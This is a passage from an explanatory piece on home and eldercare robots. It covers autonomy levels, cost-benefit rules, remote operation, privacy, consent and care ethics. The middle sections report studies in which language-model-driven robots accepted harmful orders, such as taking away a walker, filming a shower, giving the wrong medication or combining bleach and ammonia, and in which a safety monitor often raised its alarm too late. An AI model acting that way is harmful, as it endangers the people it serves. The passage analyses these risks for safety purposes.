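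How a more autonomous robot affects emergencies depends on the care it replaces. A bed sensor helps a wife who would otherwise sleep through an emergency, but a care home that replaces its night rounds with sensors may miss things a person would have noticed. Smiley's examples of what can go wrong at home include a bee sting, a puddle, a power cut and someone who gets up unsteady and hits their head. Designers will have prepared for only some of these events.

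Newer technology has clearly helped with the hazard of misread speech. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) tested an elderly-care robot on nine spoken instructions, each repeated ten times. The robot succeeded in 84 of 90 trials with a language model and in 44 with keyword-matching software. The keyword version failed completely on indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", while the language model correctly had the robot fetch something.

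The remaining errors may be harder to notice. Ambiguous phrasing led the language model to choose actions that were plausible but wrong for the system. A robot that does nothing when it fails to understand is annoying, but its user knows that something went wrong. If the robot instead brings the wrong bottle, the user may drink from it. The Marquises' robot reduces this risk by asking Brian to "answer yes or no", which leaves little to misunderstand but means he can only respond to what the robot proposes.

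Privacy depends only partly on how autonomous the robot is. A remotely driven robot sends pictures of the home to its driver, while an autonomous one might process them on board without showing them to anyone. But a robot that decides when to prompt someone about washing has to detect that he has entered the bathroom, so it must monitor him all day, whereas a robot that waits for a command can keep its camera off until then. Connected robots are also open to intruders, whatever their level of autonomy. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) notes that intruders can do physical harm from a distance by breaking into a single point on a network.

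### When a language model plans the robot's actions

Older care robots mostly choose among actions that engineers or families have listed in advance. A large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text, can turn almost any request into a series of steps, as in the *HomeBody* kitchen demonstration. Nobody has to list the robot's possible actions, but this also means that nobody has checked each one beforehand. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) explains that homes are difficult for such a robot because the safety of its next action can depend on what an object contains, what stands near it, who is present and what the robot did earlier.

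*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether language models would turn down harmful orders. Four chatbots available in December 2023 rated each of 31 harmful tasks for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable. Copilot rated one acceptable, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. The only task all four rated acceptable was taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission.

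The chatbots accepted an order to put someone's walker in the far corner, which might leave her stuck in her chair. They may have accepted it because it sounds like tidying. They did better when an order named the harm. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. In another part of the study, GPT-3.5 gave low trust ratings to blind, mute and paralysed people, whom a care robot might serve, as partners in a shared task.

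Each chatbot rated the tasks only once, no robot carried them out, and the models are now several generations old. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, ran a much larger test that was closer to real care. They put each of 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, then gave it 270 harmful instructions, including to ignore an emergency alarm, give one patient another's medicine or show someone's health records on the television. On average, 54.4% of a model's responses broke medical ethics rules. The median was 23.7% for companies' closed models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download.

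The models refused plausible instructions, such as delaying an emergency response or changing a device's settings, less often than openly destructive ones. Extra training on medical text did not significantly improve overall safety. These results cover only the models' plans, because the simulation assumed that the robot would carry out each step correctly. Another AI model judged the responses, and the two researchers checked a sample of 45.

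A hand-steered robot doesn't refuse orders either. The ability to refuse matters when a robot replaces someone who would have objected. For example, a nurse told to give one patient another patient's tablets would question the order. If the order goes to a robot instead, only the robot can question it.

In ordinary care, though, few people will order a robot to hurt someone. The more common danger is a harmless request that becomes unsafe because of something in the room. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. The robot can complete the task by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. The researchers described the scene to each language model without saying which actions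 were dangerous. A program then checked whether the model's plan reached its goal and whether it triggered a danger.

The best planner among 23 models failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but between 28% and 29% of its plans were dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple product described the results well:

share of tasks done safely ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

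Suppose a model avoids danger in half its plans. If its planning ability rises from 50% to 100%, the share of tasks it completes safely rises from 25% to 50%, and so does the share it completes dangerously, because plans that used to fail now work. Among the 18 open models in the study, planning ability ranged from almost nothing to 99.3%, while safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57%. Three closed models that reason before answering had safety awareness of 71% to 81%. The models also found privacy violations and breaches of social norms harder to recognise than physical dangers, which is a concern for a robot that enters bedrooms and bathrooms.

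Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and they worked from written descriptions. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with cameras and a two-armed robot. Their five requests included putting a can on a burner and pouring two containers into one cup. The can held compressed air, and the containers were labeled ammonia and bleach. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text how to do such things, but only 19% of the time when they controlled the robot's grippers in a simulation. On the real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials.

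Giving the models a list of the objects in the scene did not help. Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 real trials and went ahead in 18 of them. In 174 trials where the models put the can on the burner or tried to, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cited these dangers in text. The models rarely reconsidered once they had started, and only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through a task. A care robot would need to reconsider often, because a resident can walk into the kitchen after the robot has begun.

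*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports similar results for harmless requests that the surroundings made dangerous, such as switching on a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Depending on the model and how much it reasoned, 71% to 100% of these requests ended in an unsafe state, mostly in simulation. No model declined or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra did worse with more reasoning, with its unsafe outcomes rising from 71% at the lowest reasoning setting to 94%. The researchers attribute this to more capable agents being more likely to finish the job, harmful or not.

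The researchers built each scene around a hazard, while most errands in a home involve none, so these percentages are not error rates for an ordinary day. Sun, Leet and colleagues also used only one wording per task. But the tests consistently show that a robot's skill at a task is poor evidence that it will notice when the task has become dangerous.

### A break-even rule

A family or care home can compare the gain from autonomy with the added harm by using a simple rule. It should raise the level of autonomy only if

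value of the effort saved > Δp × (1 − c) × H

Δp is the increase in the probability of an error each time the robot does the task, c is the share of errors caught in time, and H is the average harm from an uncaught error. The right-hand side is therefore the expected extra harm each time the robot does the task. If the more autonomous robot makes fewer errors, Δp is negative and the added autonomy is worthwhile even if it saves no effort.

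Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot delivers medicine three times a day. Letting it deliver without a carer saves $5 of her time a day, or about $1.67 per delivery. Errors rise from 1 in 10,000 deliveries to 1 in 2,000, so Δp is 0.0005 − 0.0001 = 0.0004. People catch half of all errors, which leaves 0.0002 extra uncaught errors per delivery. Dividing $1.67 by 0.0002 gives about $8,300, so autonomy pays only if an uncaught error costs less than that on average.

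Suppose the same robot fetches the post once a day and makes many more mistakes, such as dropping a letter or bringing a neighbour's parcel.

| Invented figures | Medicine | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Carer time saved per delivery | $1.67 | $1.00 |
| Errors at the lower level of autonomy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors at the higher level | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Share of errors caught | Half | Half |
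| Extra uncaught errors per delivery | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 105 |
| Autonomy pays if an uncaught error costs less than | About $8,300 | About $105 |

The post is probably a better errand to automate than the medicine, even though the robot is 40 times more likely to make a mistake with it. Most lost letters cost far less than $105, while a wrong dose that puts someone in hospital can easily cost more than $8,300.

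Because H is an average, rare accidents can determine whether autonomy is worthwhile. If one uncaught medicine error in ten leads to a hospital stay that costs $20,000 and the others do no harm, H is $2,000 and autonomy is worthwhile. For someone taking stronger drugs, half of the errors might lead to that stay, which raises H to $10,000, and autonomy is no longer worthwhile. Rare accidents can rule out autonomy even for handling the post. If one uncaught error in 200 leaves an envelope on the floor and causes a fall that costs $30,000, that adds $150 to H and takes it over the limit.

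The rule is useful because it makes people consider each errand separately and shows which number they most need to find out. For the post, a family can guess H roughly and still get the right answer. For medicine, they would need good estimates of every figure, which they are unlikely to have.

### Where the rule can mislead

Care homes rarely know Δp. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) found that few studies systematically report how these robots fail or what carers should do when the system is uncertain. If a home assumes that the robot's error rate with medicine is 1 in 2,000 but the true rate is 1 in 500, the break-even cost falls from about $8,300 to about $1,750. Ninety trials like those in the speech test are far too few to tell these two rates apart.

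A single household is unlikely to notice the problem quickly either. At the invented rates, a household with three deliveries a day would go from one uncaught error about every 18 years to one every four years or slightly less. The family could use the robot for two years and reasonably conclude that it never makes mistakes. A care home with 50 such residents would have about 11 extra uncaught errors a year, so it has more reason to keep records and a better chance of learning from them.

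The share of errors caught may also fall as autonomy rises, because supervisors stop paying attention to a robot that rarely fails, or because the whole purpose was to let them leave. The short rule uses the same c for both levels. A more accurate version calculates the uncaught errors at each level and subtracts:

extra harm = [p₁ × (1 − c₁) − p₀ × (1 − c₀)] × H

Here p₀ is the error rate and c₀ is the share of errors caught at the lower level of autonomy, and p₁ and c₁ are the same quantities at the higher level. If people catch half the medicine errors with a carer in the room but only a tenth once she has left, the break-even cost drops from $8,300 to about $4,200. The longer version also covers a case that the short one misses, in which a robot makes no more errors than before, so that Δp is zero, but does more harm because nobody is there to catch them.

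*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI system could catch a robot's dangerous actions in time, using 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots about to cause harm. For each video, the researchers marked the best time to stop the robot, from the first visible sign of danger to just before the accident became unavoidable. The best model raised the alarm within that window in only 22% of the videos. It flagged danger at some point in 97% of them, but in more than half the alarm came before the robot had done anything that pointed to danger.

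An early alarm can still prevent an accident, so c is not simply 22%. But a robot that stops before every real hazard and many imaginary ones will soon annoy its users, who may turn the monitor off. Pu and colleagues' own monitor also took about three seconds to respond, and they note that hazards in a changing scene typically develop within one second. Such a monitor might catch a pan left on the stove, but it would be too slow to stop an arm that is about to hit someone.

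Adding up savings and harm in dollars hides that they often fall on different people. Brenda Marquis told the Associated Press that she can now go to a mahjong game because "Robbie's gonna take care of him". She gains the afternoon, but her husband, Brian, would be the one hurt if the robot missed an emergency. Brian also benefits from the robot's prompts and from having a less exhausted wife. In a care home the split is sharper, because the employer saves the wages while the resident bears the risk of a medication error. A manager who sets H at what the home would pay in compensation will probably choose more autonomy than the resident would. It is better to do the calculation twice, once for the carer or employer and once for the person receiving care, and to be wary of any errand that is worthwhile only for the carer or employer.

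If nobody else would bring the tablets, p₀ should include every missed dose, and even a fairly unreliable robot may be an improvement. Smiley objects that people cannot assume a robot is better than nothing. It could give someone food that they are allergic to or injure fragile skin, and relatives who rely on it may do less. Both arguments can be right for different errands. A robot that forgets to bring water leaves a person no worse off than if they had no help, but one that brings the wrong medicine does harm that would not have happened without it.

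Some harms should be ruled out no matter how much a robot would save. Simply comparing savings with expected costs could justify filming every resident in the shower to detect falls, or moving everyone's walkers out of the way so that the cleaning robot finishes sooner, if it saved enough labour. Azeem and colleagues instead call a system unsafe if it fails dangerously on even one prompt. They want developers to find and correct the cause before anyone uses the system, much as engineers treat a critical fault in a new aircraft.

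That standard would rule out all care robots and most human carers if it applied to every possible accident, since nobody can promise never to drop a cup of hot tea. It works better for particular actions. A care home cannot guarantee that a robot will never hurt anyone, but it can keep the robot away from the controlled drugs, switch off its camera in bathrooms and forbid it to move a walker unless the owner asks. These restrictions should not depend on the robot's language model refusing, because the models seldom refused in Sun, Leet and colleagues' trials. The break-even rule can then help to choose among the remaining errands, but it does not replace the risk assessment the law may require.

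## Deciding who controls the robot

Keeping a robot's autonomy low means a person makes more of its decisions, but that person may not be the one it serves. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis has a robot that does nothing unless someone steers it. If she holds the controls, she decides when it enters her bedroom and which drawer it opens. If an employee of the manufacturer steers it from an office, the robot is no more autonomous, but a stranger makes those decisions. Both cases would be level 2, teleoperation, on Beer, Fisk and Rogers's scale, because a person plans the robot's actions in each and the scale doesn't distinguish who that person is.

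### Four arrangements

A robot can act by itself or under someone's direct control, and in either case the user or an outsider can be in charge.

| Arrangement | Who decides how to do the task | Who guides the robot during it | What the user has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | User | User | The effort of steering |
| Programmed by the user | User, in advance | Robot | The work of teaching it, and of noticing when the lesson is out of date |
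| Operated by a third party | Operator | Operator | Someone else seeing into the home |
| Autonomous on the maker's program | Manufacturer | Robot | Choices that the user had no part in |

The second arrangement depends on end-user programming, in which the user shows or tells the robot what it will later do by itself. Someone might guide the robot's arm through watering one plant and then leave it to water the plants every Monday. The questionnaire that let New Hampshire families rewrite a robot's plan is another example, although there the relatives programmed the robot that assisted the person with dementia.

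### How much control people expect to feel

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, compared all four arrangements in an online survey of 21 people recruited at an American university. Participants were aged 18 to 34, eighteen were women, and few had much experience with robots. They watched a 90-second video of Hello Robot's Stretch working in people's homes, then read descriptions of four versions of it, one for each arrangement. For each version, they rated six statements from 1 to 5, covering control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. The researchers averaged the six ratings to measure participants' sense of agency.

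The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings:

sense of agency = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980(A × T) + 1.250R

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if a person steers it. T is 1 if a third party (an operator or the manufacturer) controls or programs the robot. R is 1 if the user trusts that third party.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | 3.365 | 3.4 |
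| Programmed by the user | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Operated by a third party | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |
| Operated by a trusted third party | 3.365 − 1.996 + 1.250 | 2.6 |
| Autonomous on the maker's program | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |

Making the robot autonomous lowers its rating by 0.865 when the user is in charge, but raises it by only about 0.1 (−0.865 + 0.980) when an outsider is in charge. The latter difference was not significant, so it seemed to matter little to participants whether an outsider steered the robot live or programmed it in advance.

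Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot can act autonomously and still leave its user with a strong sense of agency, provided the user programs it. The claim that the user keeps some sense of agency is well supported, since a score of 2.5 is clearly better than 1.5. But "strong" is generous, because 2.5 is below the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. Even the robot that participants would steer themselves scored only a little above the midpoint, perhaps because they had never driven one.

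The figure for a trusted operator is the least certain. The trust coefficient has a standard error of 0.368, so its 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 2.0, which would put the rating between 1.9 and 3.3. The researchers also identified trust from people's comments. People who trust strangers may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the model does not show that a company could raise a suspicious customer's rating by earning her trust.

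The descriptions participants read also differed in more than who controlled the robot. The autonomous robot could start chores without an order. The programmed robot came with a controller that let the user take over if they disliked what it was doing, and this override may explain part of its advantage. The professional operator could log in whenever the robot was on. An operator who needed the user's permission each time would probably reduce the sense of agency less.

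### Which arrangement people want for which task

In the second part of the survey, participants ranked the four robots for eight household situations. The researchers dropped two of the situations from the analysis because participants found them confusing or interpreted them differently.

| Risk | Tasks | How participants ranked the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Watering plants and bringing in the post while the user is away | The autonomous and user-programmed robots did best. The other two most often came last |
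| Medium | Playing a board game with the user's ill mother and feeding the dog while the user is away | The user-controlled robot most often came first. Opinions on second place were mixed |
| High | Making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine for the user after surgery | The user-controlled robot came first by a wide margin. The autonomous one came last |

For plants and post, more than 90% of the participants who stressed the low risk ranked one of the two self-acting robots first. Over a third raised concerns about security or trust, such as a stranger reading the address on a parcel. A few preferred the remote operator because they wanted a human involved without having to do anything themselves, while others did not want to waste a professional's time on such trivial tasks.

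Participants found a human operator more attractive for the medium-risk tasks. One compared having a stranger feed the dog through the robot to hiring a pet sitter, and another thought the mother would feel less lonely if a person were operating the robot. Even so, 43% ranked the programmed robot above the outside operator, including all of the roughly 20% who mentioned distrusting third parties.

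For the snack and the medicine, half of the participants cited the high risk and their wish for more control. But steering the robot themselves is not necessarily safer. Someone recovering from surgery may be drowsy, and the volunteers in Olatunji and colleagues' telepresence trial rated their success highest on an errand that half of them had left incomplete. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants rated the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted their own ability to drive it. A parent worried about allergies might do better to fill one shelf with safe snacks and let the robot take things only from there, so that the parent decides what is safe without having to drive the robot.

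Nobody in the study used a robot. The sample was small, young and mostly college-educated, and the researchers did not set out to recruit people with disabilities, though they recommend doing so next. Steering a robot to the medicine cabinet could take half an hour for a man in pain who needs several seconds per command, while a student might imagine it as a minor chore. The rankings are therefore better evidence about how relatives might want to run a robot than about what its most dependent users would choose.

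### Humanoids sold with a remote operator

Third-party operation is already part of a consumer product. The American company 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid robot, in late October 2025. Fortune (2026) gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default. If it does not know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", an employee who guides it remotely while it learns. Owners can also pilot it themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. The owner can therefore switch between three of the four arrangements from chore to chore.

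The chief executive of the company that makes NEO, Bernt Børnich, has admitted that remote operators would at first do most of the robot's work, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter, a person wearing a headset controlled everything NEO did. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot, NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can do only very basic things on its own, such as opening a door. Much of this describes the robot around its launch, and it may since have learned to do more alone.

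Few families can test these claims yet. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026. The company has been testing the robot in its employees' homes, as Børnich explains in 1X's *NEO Factory*. The Chinese company Unitree also tells customers to expect remote operation for most tasks, BGR notes. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to the robot's hands, durability and AI.

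1X does not yet sell NEO for care. The company is still working towards helping elderly parents and disabled people, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. But the trade publication The Robot Report has argued that 1X should make remote operation the product itself, with workers miles away running robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. Remote operation could help a family like the Marquises, who cannot find enough local care workers, because the worker could live anywhere. It would not reduce labour much if each robot needs its own operator while it works, and a stranger would still be in control of the robot.

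The same article sensibly recommends telling people when someone is controlling the robot remotely. It also recommends protecting the operators' anonymity, which is harder to reconcile with care. If trust matters as much as the survey suggests, a company that uses a different stranger each time gives up the main thing that could make remote control tolerable. It could assign the same few operators to each household and introduce them by first name, as a home care agency might, without revealing their surnames or where they live.

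### What the operator sees, and who agreed to it

A 1X operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye height, and can hear what people say. SMARTmania describes the controls the company promises. The operator works in the United States and can connect only for a session the owner has scheduled. The owner must then let the operator in with a spoken command or on the phone. Lights where the robot's ears would be change colour while someone is connected. The company also promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners bar the robot from certain rooms.

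These controls are much stricter than those in the survey, where an operator could log in at any time. But as the Czech report points out, blurring faces does not hide the letters on the table, and a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. The controls protect privacy less well in care than in housework, because a robot that helps someone wash or dress has to enter the rooms that people most want to close off. Its operator also needs to see where an arm is before pulling a sleeve over it, so blurring the person would make the help less safe.

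1X's statements about data are harder to reconcile. Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that buyers enter a "social contract" because 1X cannot improve the robot without their data, and eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* repeats the remark. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask everyone who pre-ordered to agree to let human operators look into their home. Yet 1X promises in its FAQ, which TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes, that customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

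Both can be true if there are two permissions, one for an operator to look in during a chore and another for the company to keep the recording as training data. A buyer should insist on deciding them separately. She may be happy for someone to watch the robot load her dishwasher but not want the video to train other people's robots for years. The company has also promised to encrypt the data, not to sell it and not to build profiles of users. Those promises limit what happens to a recording, but not what the operator sees during the session.

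Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who places a pre-order declares that they have read and consent to the company's privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated one day earlier, covers website visits, orders, marketing and job applications, but does not mention the robot's cameras or its remote operators. A customer who accepted those terms and paid the $200 deposit therefore had not given informed consent to a remote operator looking around the bedroom. 1X may well ask for that consent separately before delivery, and a family should read that request more carefully than the pre-order terms.

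Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich also describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which the robot works better for people who share more. This is a fair exchange for a healthy buyer, who can refuse and fold the laundry by hand. Someone who relies on the robot to reach a drink has much less freedom to refuse, so any company selling such a robot for care should keep the essential tasks working for people who share nothing.

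### When the user cannot operate or supervise the robot

All of these safeguards assume an owner who can schedule a session, recognise the coloured lights and end the connection. People may lack some of these abilities for different reasons. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, knows what he wants and can tell when a robot is getting it wrong. He mostly needs a way of giving commands that does not exhaust him. A man with advanced dementia may be able to press every button and still not know what the robot is for or that a stranger is looking through it, so making the buttons easier to use will not help him.

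If his daughter buys the robot, she is the "owner" who lets the operator in, but he is the person on camera. His consent is separate from hers, and so is the consent of the home care worker who comes in the mornings.

**A relative** knows things that no program contains, such as which cardigan her father means by "the good one". A daughter can choose the robot's tasks, answer its questions from another city, or steer it. In Yang and colleagues' survey, the user-controlled robot did best for the board game with an ill mother. But the user was the adult child, so for the mother a third party was operating the robot, and the survey did not ask how much control she would feel. Relatives also sleep and go to work, so a robot that needs a daughter's decision may have to wait all night. And a father may not want his daughter to see him on the toilet, even if he would accept a nurse.

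**A carer in the room** can notice what a camera misses, such as a hand gripping the chair in fear, and can stop the robot at once. Carers are therefore the best controllers for lifting, and for feeding someone who may choke and cannot signal. However, this arrangement saves the least labour. A home can save more by asking the carer to control only the riskiest steps. She might position a resident in a hoist and stay until he is safely seated, then let a robot tidy the room without her. But she has her own reasons to hurry, so a resident who cannot complain needs someone else to check occasionally how the robot is treating him.

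**Advance instructions** let people make decisions while they still can. Soon after a diagnosis, a woman could record which jobs she would accept from a robot, which rooms it should stay out of, whether a company's employee may ever connect to it, and who should decide once she no longer can. She could also teach it how she likes things done, so that it would represent her after her memory had failed. Some participants in the survey valued teaching a robot this way because it would then represent them when they were away.

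Her wishes may change, however. The man in New Hampshire who grew tired of his shoe reminder could say so, but someone who has lost most of her speech may only be able to push the robot away. Software cannot reliably determine whether she is confused, is in pain or has stopped liking tea. The instructions should have a review date, perhaps every three months, and a named person to update them. They should never authorise the robot to continue after she refuses. If she pushes the cup away, the robot should withdraw and, if the drink matters medically, call someone.

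**More robot autonomy** lets the robot help when nobody else is available, without an operator looking into the home. Someone like Evans can still choose what the robot does. For the man with dementia, the maker's program decides, and he cannot check it. Autonomy therefore suits jobs that do little harm if they go wrong unobserved, such as opening the curtains or putting a glass of water within reach, but it is a bad way to deliver his tablets. An autonomous robot can also telephone the daughter when its instructions do not cover a situation, provided she has agreed to answer.

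### Control without commands

*Implicit control* could give some control back to people who find commands difficult. The robot slows down, waits or goes ahead according to what the user's body is already doing, without being told to. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Control Without Control*, where they argue that users can feel in control of an autonomous robot that adjusts to their natural behaviour.

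The researchers re-examined comments from people who had tried two robotic feeding systems. With the first, WAFFLE, the user wears glasses that pick up head movements and the vibrations of chewing and talking. The system's Obi arm waits while the person is busy and advances when they seem ready. The second, CRAFTT, films the user's face and checks for signs of discomfort in small expressions, head movements and gaze. It compares these with the person's baseline, then adjusts how fast the fork approaches and how far from the mouth it stops.

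All seven relevant comments about effort with WAFFLE and all four with CRAFTT described the system as less work. Of the relevant comments about control, 11 of 15 for WAFFLE and 13 of 15 for CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot responded to the user. One of the two WAFFLE testers with motor impairments felt in charge of the meal because the robot stopped when they wanted it to. One CRAFTT user liked the adaptive robot because it was faster and another because it was slower. The system could satisfy both because it adapted to each user separately.

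A few WAFFLE testers disagreed and preferred a rival version that waited for an open mouth, because it gave them a definite signal to send. Others found that the robot failed to detect that they were still chewing, so they had to keep watching it, and some felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A misread cue is worse than a misread command in one respect, since the user may not know what she did to cause it.

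The evidence is suggestive at best. Of the 43 people in the two original studies, only WAFFLE's two testers had motor impairments, and Gupta and colleagues do not report testing anyone with dementia. Some of the researchers had helped build the systems, and one person coded each system's comments. CRAFTT's users had answered a question about which robot they would keep and why, which did not mention control.

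Users can also overestimate how much control they have. One CRAFTT user was convinced that their reactions could stop the robot, but the system adjusted its speed and stopping distance, which is not an emergency stop. Someone who relies on a grimace to halt a fork needs to know that it will work every time. The researchers suggest combining implicit control with other forms, such as an explicit safety override. They also suspect that people who would otherwise depend on a caregiver may feel in control even if the system is somewhat unreliable. That may be true when the fork arrives late, but it is less convincing when the fork arrives early, because the people who most need the robot are also the least able to push it away.

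For people with dementia, the most promising feature is that the user has nothing to learn. A person who cannot remember a voice command may still turn her head away when she has had enough. A caregiver would normally take that as a refusal, and a robot could do the same. But this works only if the user gives such cues and they mean what the designers assume. Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, and a stroke can paralyse half of it, so a system that relies on facial expressions might fail to detect discomfort. Until someone tests these systems with such users, a caregiver should stay close enough to notice discomfort that the camera misses.

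A family can combine these arrangements by giving each job to whoever can do it best. Suppose a woman with moderate dementia lives alone and her son lives two hours away. The robot could open her curtains and bring water by itself, following a routine that she and her son taught it, and back off whenever she turns away. Her son could answer its questions in the evenings, and a visiting nurse could handle her medication. If the family also wants a company's operator to control the robot for the laundry, the son could book the session for a time when a neighbour is there to explain to his mother who is looking through the robot. The record of every connection should also go to his sister, because their mother could not tell anyone if a stranger logged in.

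## Deciding which care a robot should not take over

Giving each job to whoever does it best assumes that a robot may do any job it is good at. Some philosophers argue that certain kinds of care should stay with people even if a robot could provide them without mistakes. The break-even rule cannot settle this, because it counts only the effort a robot saves and the harm it causes. It leaves out the company that a person wanted and may lose, even to a robot that never drops anyone.

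### Is the result all that matters?

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) first asks what an activity is for, in order to work out what a robot would take away. An activity is *goal-directed* if its point lies mainly outside it. Driving is an example, since most people drive to get somewhere and would accept any safe, quick way of arriving. An activity is *practice-oriented* if its point lies mostly in doing it. Friends who meet for a drink exchange news and quench their thirst, but they would not accept a newsletter and a glass of water as a substitute. Many activities are both. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let a robot take over the goal-directed part of a care task as long as a person keeps the practice-oriented part.

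Their clearest example is collecting urine from children who are having chemotherapy. The drugs in the urine can pass through a nurse's skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe designed a robot on paper, the "wee-bot", to do only the dangerous part. It drives to the child's room, waits for the nurse to confirm that she is there, takes the sample from the toilet and brings it back to her. She decides whether to send it to the laboratory. The child still sees a nurse, who is still responsible for passing on the result.

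Lifting is harder to divide. It involves moving someone from bed to wheelchair at a safe angle and speed, but it is also a time when a frail person learns to trust the carer, and when the carer makes eye contact and can notice a change in the person's condition. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think these two sides of lifting cannot be physically separated. That is true of a robot that lifts someone with no carer present, but less true of a powered hoist, which bears the person's weight while the carer who controls it can talk to them throughout. In this case, a tool with limited autonomy preserves human contact that a more autonomous robot would remove.

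The same test can be extended to bathing, feeding and conversation.

| Care | The result | What else may matter | What a robot could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | A safe move from bed to chair | Trust, eye contact, and a carer's chance to notice weakness or confusion | The weight |
| Bathing | Clean skin | Privacy, gentleness, and a carer's chance to notice sores or bruises | Raising a bath seat, or washing where the person asks it to |
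| Feeding | Enough food, safely swallowed | Company, and control over the meal | Moving the fork while a companion sits at the table |
| Conversation | An answer, if the person wanted a fact | Nearly everything | Telling someone when lunch is, or placing a call to a friend |

People can reasonably fill in the third column differently. In van Wynsberghe's bathing example, a nurse draws a curtain around the bed before washing a patient, which gives the patient privacy and dignity. A man who feels exposed in front of any carer might prefer to have no one else in the room. For one woman, being lifted is only a way to reach the toilet, while for another it may be the only time anyone touches her that morning. When both views are legitimate, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let the person choose.

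They add that a nursing home cannot follow every resident's preference, because it also has staff and procedures to consider, and that people who do not want a machine need a real alternative. If a home buys lifting robots and then cuts its staff, a resident who refuses the robot may have to stay in bed.

### Deception and lost human contact

Sparrow and Sparrow consider it misguided and unethical to replace genuine social interaction with robot imitations (*In the hands of machines?*, 2006). A robot can ask a woman how she slept, but it does not care about the answer. If she feels looked after because she believes it cares, her comfort depends on a false belief.

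One reply is that a robot can give real comfort without feeling real concern. People cry at films without being fooled by them, and someone who strokes the robotic seal Paro knowing it is a machine has not been deceived either. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) gives a reason why comfort may not be enough. He describes a future in which robots provide all the care for very old people and calls it a dystopia, because he judges it by objective elements of welfare rather than by how happy people are. On this view, a contented resident whom nobody visits is still badly off. There is also a practical problem, even for someone who rejects that theory of welfare, because high satisfaction scores would not reveal that a home had replaced its visitors with machines.

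Many people share the intuition that human contact matters for well-being. In a discussion of good care published by the think tank IEET, the philosopher John Danaher suggests that this intuition probably reflects more specific things, such as empathy and emotional relationships. A rushed carer who washes someone in silence provides human contact but little of either. A robot that connects a video call to an old friend may do more for that person, because the friend offers empathy.

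The comparison with films is weaker for someone with dementia, who may not remember that the robot is a machine. They could think the recorded caregiver in the New Hampshire wandering protocol is in the house. Designers can reduce the deception by having the robot introduce the recording as a message and by avoiding scripts in which the robot claims to be lonely or to have missed someone.

*Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, a systematic review of the literature on older people, finds it contradictory when supporters argue, as they often do, that social robots will give carers more time to talk to residents, because the robots take on social interaction themselves. Many of the examples in that literature are jobs that simpler machines could do just as well, such as disinfecting door handles, carrying things and lifting. The reviewers also point out that carrying and dressing often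 bring a carer and a resident together. Even a delivery robot that never speaks may therefore remove a visit when it brings the water jug. Before buying a robot, a home should count how often someone stops to talk to each resident, and then repeat the count a few months later.

### Isolation and restraint

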